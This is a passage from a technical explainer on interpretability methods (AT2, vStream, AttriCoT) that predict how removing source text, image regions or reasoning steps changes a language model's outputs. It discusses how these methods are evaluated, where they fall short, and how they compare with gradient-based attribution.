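1. Let the model respond to 2,000 prompts and record its attention weights.
2. Mask about half of the source tokens at random and compute the new probability of a sentence in the response. Do this 32 times for each prompt.
3. Convert these probabilities to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and adjust the coefficients, which start out equal, to make the predictions correlate with them as strongly as possible.

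The mask hides a token in every layer and head, so it removes the token and renormalises the remaining attention weights throughout the model. Training AT2 takes 64,000 forward passes. The main alternative is to fit a separate linear model to removals from each new text, which needs at least 32 passes per text to do about as well. AT2 therefore starts to save computation after about 2,000 texts.

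Because a correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions, AT2 learns which sources matter more than others, but not how far the probability will fall when one is removed. Anyone testing its scores for agreement, as Madsen and colleagues define it, would have to calibrate them first.

### What the coefficient replaces

AT2 multiplies each attention weight by a coefficient $\theta_h$, whereas weight times gradient multiplies it by that token's own gradient. Each head's coefficient is learned in advance from experiments and is the same for every token and text. It is roughly a typical value of the gradient for that head.

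Unlike gradient methods, AT2 needs no backward pass. Its coefficients also come from removing text completely, so a flat spot in the softmax or the output doesn't distort its scores the way it distorts a gradient.

The drawback is that a single coefficient can't distinguish between tokens that the same head attends to. In the three-token example, the head's weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and any positive coefficient leaves token 1 with the highest score, although token 2 contributes most. AT2 can correct the order only by using another head. Suppose a second head has weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 on the same tokens. With both coefficients at 1, the scores are 0.7, 1.1 and 0.2, which puts the tokens in the right order even if the second head doesn't affect the output.

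A fixed coefficient also fails when a head's role changes with the input. If a head's attention raises the probability of the response in half of the training examples and lowers it equally in the other half, the best coefficient is about zero, even though the head matters in every example. Such changes may be common. A study on the website of MATS, an AI safety research programme, examined every head in GPT-2 Small and estimated that at least 90% have several unrelated roles. This matters less if most of a head's roles involve attending to text relevant to the next word, because its attention then usually points to influential text in any role.

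### How well AT2 predicts removals

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two measures. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between predicted and measured probabilities over many random removals. The top-5 drop is the fall in the response's log-probability after removing the five highest-scoring sources.

They tested AT2 with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on summarising news and answering questions about documents, and with DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out its reasoning, on attributing answers to that reasoning. AT2 did better than averaged attention on both measures. Averaged attention was especially poor on Phi-3.5-mini, where AT2 still did about as well as linear models fitted separately to each text using many removals. The attention weights therefore contained information about the effect of removing text that averaging had hidden. Serrano and Smith's finding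 that raw weights rank items poorly doesn't rule this out, since their classifiers had only one final attention layer to rank by.

AT2 also beat a weak gradient baseline. The baseline adds up the absolute gradients at each token's embedding, so it measures sensitivity rather than contribution and has no sign. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not compare AT2 with weight times gradient or with relevance propagation.

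Scoring a text takes less than half the time of a forward pass and about an eighth of the time of a backward pass. This includes the time to recompute the attention weights, because fast implementations such as FlashAttention never store the full grid. The saved internal states let AT2 recompute only the weights it needs.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by using them to discard passages from HotpotQA, a dataset where each question requires facts from two passages mixed with irrelevant ones. Keeping only the highest-scoring passages improved the answers, and worked better than selecting passages by averaged attention or by a linear model fitted to 32 removals.

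### Sources that interact

Cohen-Wang and colleagues say that attention weights capture only the "first-order effects" of removing text, meaning effects that add up across tokens, not the linear approximation behind a gradient. A sum of the scores can't represent two sources that depend on each other.

Suppose a document has two relevant sentences, and the quantity to predict is 1 if the model can answer and 0 if it can't. In one case, both sentences state the same fact, so either is enough. In the other, they state different facts and the model needs both. The table compares the measured drops with the best additive fit to all four combinations of keeping and removing the sentences.

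| | Either sentence is enough | Both sentences are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Measured drop, one removed | 0 | 1 |
| Measured drop, both removed | 1 | 1 |
| Additive prediction, one removed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Additive prediction, both removed | 1 | 1 |

The scores are identical in the two cases, although removing one sentence has no effect in the first and the full effect in the second. Linear models fitted to each text separately have the same problem, so better features would not solve it. The scores also depend on how much of the other text is missing. AT2 trains on texts with about half the tokens removed, so it learns a token's average effect in those texts, which may differ from its effect in the full text.

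Another limit is that AT2's score for a position is the same whichever word the model writes there, because the model computes its attention weights before it selects the word. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, for example, it probably attends to text that is relevant to both. A gradient can be taken for either word, or for the difference between them.

### Removing regions of an image

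Kang and colleagues applied the same idea to vision-language models that generate long chains of reasoning about an image. Their method, vStream, shows which parts of the image support each step while the model is still generating its response.

It first groups the image into regions, typically 16 to 128, by clustering the features of a separate vision model. For each region and step, it averages the attention weights in every head and multiplies the averages by learned coefficients. Training again uses 2,000 examples with 32 random masks each, and takes about four and a half hours on one GPU. Replacing the coefficients with a larger neural network did not improve accuracy.

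The table gives averages over five kinds of task for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. TAM is a method based on the model's intermediate activations. The last row averages the 20 combinations in which Kang and colleagues trained the coefficients on one kind of task and tested them on another.

| Score | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Averaged attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
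| Input gradient | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| TAM | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| Learned coefficients, all tasks | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |
| Learned coefficients, a different task | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.024 |

The learned coefficients match the best gradient-based method and are about 100 times faster. The results on the other three models are similar.

Random scores reach 0.31, although random numbers should not correlate with the effects of removing single regions. This is probably because the test removes random sets of regions, as AT2's version of the measure does. Random positive scores would then correlate with the effect of removal, since keeping more regions tends to raise both the total score and the probability of the response. Averaged attention, at 0.40, is therefore only slightly better than random scores.

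Kang and colleagues also report that predicted effects account for 65% of the variance in measured effects ($R^2 = 0.65$). As with AT2, the training objective doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions, so this figure presumably allows for rescaling them.

### Why attention weights contain this information

Kang and colleagues give two arguments that attention should predict the effect of removing a region. Larger weights add more of the region's content to a head's output, and they also increase the gradient that flows back to the region through the values.

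Both arguments describe the direct route through the values. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the route through the queries and keys, and everything later layers do with the result. Both arguments also rely on the coefficients to account for the content of the value vectors, which the coefficients can do only on average.

The features also omit indirect effects, because they contain only the attention from the current step. An earlier reasoning step may read a number from a chart, and the current step may then read the number from that earlier step. Masking that part of the chart blocks this route, because it stops every position from reading the region. If the current step's attention to the region is zero, the predicted effect is zero too. Kang and colleagues present this as a correct property of their method, but it is correct only if the region has no indirect effect.

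Indirect effects therefore improve the predictions only when they correlate with direct attention. They probably often do, since a model that has used part of an image may well attend to it again. But this is a pattern in the training examples, and the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

### Removing steps from a chain of thought

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, attribute each step of a model's written reasoning to earlier steps and to the question. Their method, AttriCoT, treats the average log-probability of step $t$ as a sum of effects, one for each earlier unit of text:

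$$S_t = \gamma_t + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\, I_\tau$$

Here $I_\tau$ is 1 if unit $\tau$ is present and 0 if it has been removed, and $\gamma_t$ is a constant. By default, AttriCoT removes each unit once and fits the coefficients by linear regression. Since there is one removal per coefficient and no regularisation, the fit is exact, and $\beta_{\tau,t}$ is the measured drop when unit $\tau$ is missing. The linear model adds to these measurements only when removals of two units at once are included.

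To compare methods, Wei and colleagues drew perturbation curves. They removed the highest-ranked earlier units, up to 20% of them, and plotted the fall in the log-probability of the step being explained. A larger area under the curve means the highest-ranked text had more influence on that step. The table shows the areas for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Ranking | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
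|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| AttriCoT with added pairs | 232.4 | 218.6 | 139.7 | 168.0 |
| Thought Anchors | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| Asking GPT-OSS-120B, with an example | 135.8 | 142.6 | 62.1 | 72.1 |
| Changing attention in one block | 107.1 | 87.4 | 65.7 | 58.3 |
| The same, with training | 101.4 | 111.4 | 61.9 | 56.0 |

Thought Anchors also removes one sentence at a time but measures the change in the model's whole distribution over next tokens. AttriCoT has an advantage in this test because the first point on each curve repeats a removal AttriCoT has already measured. Also removing pairs of steps doubled the computation but barely helped, so interactions between pairs seem to matter little for the ranking.

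The attention method in the last two rows was meant to avoid running the full model for every removal. It sets a unit's attention weights to zero in all the heads of one transformer block and renormalises the rest. It then passes the result through that block's MLP layer and on to the model's output layer, skipping any blocks in between. In the trained version, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned this shortcut on ten problems.

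The low scores are weak evidence about attention itself, because the method ignores the unit's effect in all other blocks and the shortcut is a crude substitute for the rest of the model. The result also depends on the block, ranging from 31.5 to 65.7 in DS-Qwen3-8B, and the table shows the best of the five blocks tried for each model. Without a random ranking for comparison, it is hard to tell how much information even the best block provides.

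AttriCoT, vStream and AT2 all keep the text being explained as the model originally wrote it. Suppose the model works out in one step that the answer is 12 and repeats it in the next. Removing the first step may hardly change the probability of the final answer, because the second still contains 12. But without the first step, the model might never have written the second. Wei and colleagues call these effects "local" for this reason, and contrast them with methods that make the model write the rest of its reasoning again.

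### A predictor need not be a cause

The attention method of Wei and colleagues changes the weights and calculates the result, yet it produces a poor ranking, while AT2 makes good predictions without changing any head's weights. The two methods can't be compared directly because they were tested on different models with different measures, but the contrast shows that predicting an effect is different from causing it.

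Suppose two heads always attend to the same tokens, but later layers use only the first head's output. The two heads supply identical features, so training can't distinguish them. If their coefficients start out equal, they stay equal, even though removing the second head wouldn't change the model's output.

A coefficient can also understate a head's importance. A head that always reads from the first token may be essential to the model, but its weights don't help predict which sentence matters, so its coefficient can be close to zero.

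A large coefficient therefore doesn't show that the text influences the output through that head. A test would set the source's attention weights to zero in only the heads with the largest coefficients, then compare the result with the same change in other heads. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report no such test. They claim faithfulness only to the effects of removing sources, which their experiments support.

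Measuring the causal role of attention heads is harder than predicting the effect of removing text. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) first removed heads one at a time, and the results suggested that many heads together move information from the image to the text. Its proposed method therefore removes 75% of the heads at once to reduce the influence of interactions between them. Removing more than half at a time produced rankings that needed fewer heads to reach the same faithfulness.

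A good predictor is enough for citing sources or discarding irrelevant passages, where it doesn't matter why the predictor works. Someone who wants to change the model's behaviour by editing its attention, or to know how the model uses its input, needs more than good predictions.

### Outside the training examples

Using learned coefficients to explain a text assumes that the text resembles the ones they were learned from, whereas a gradient is computed on the text itself and doesn't require this assumption.

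AT2 did about as well when Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained it on a general dataset as when they trained it on the test task. But for documents, the general dataset consisted of summarising, extracting information and answering questions, which the test tasks also required. The result shows that users needn't retrain AT2 for each new collection of documents, but it provides little evidence about very different uses.

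Kang and colleagues also tested a larger change, using coefficients trained on a different kind of task. The average LDS was 0.59, compared with 0.72 for coefficients trained on the same kind. They report that most pairs of tasks kept 75 to 90% of their performance, but only about two thirds of the average advantage over the random score of 0.31 remained. The transferred coefficients still beat averaged attention, but they did worse than the plain input gradient, which requires no training. Coefficients transferred well between mathematics and science, probably because both use diagrams, but poorly from mathematics to documents.

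Each set of coefficients is also specific to one model. Kang and colleagues trained a separate set for each of their four models, and the AT2 package on PyPI, a repository of Python software, also points to coefficients learned for particular models. Fine-tuning a model could make its old coefficients wrong without any visible sign, especially if the training directly changes attention, as in the experiments of Pruthi and colleagues.

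Kang and colleagues took their training features only from examples that the model answered correctly. When the model's reasoning leads to a wrong answer, the predicted effects start to match the measured effects less well after about 20% of the steps. The scores are therefore less reliable for finding the source of an error.

This also complicates Kang and colleagues' finding that the predicted effects shift between regions more in unsuccessful reasoning, with an average path length of 0.006 compared with 0.003 in successful reasoning. They interpret the longer paths as the model switching between hypotheses. But noisier predictions would also produce longer paths, even if the model's actual use of the image were equally steady in both cases. Repeating the analysis with measured effects on a sample of the reasoning would distinguish between the two explanations.
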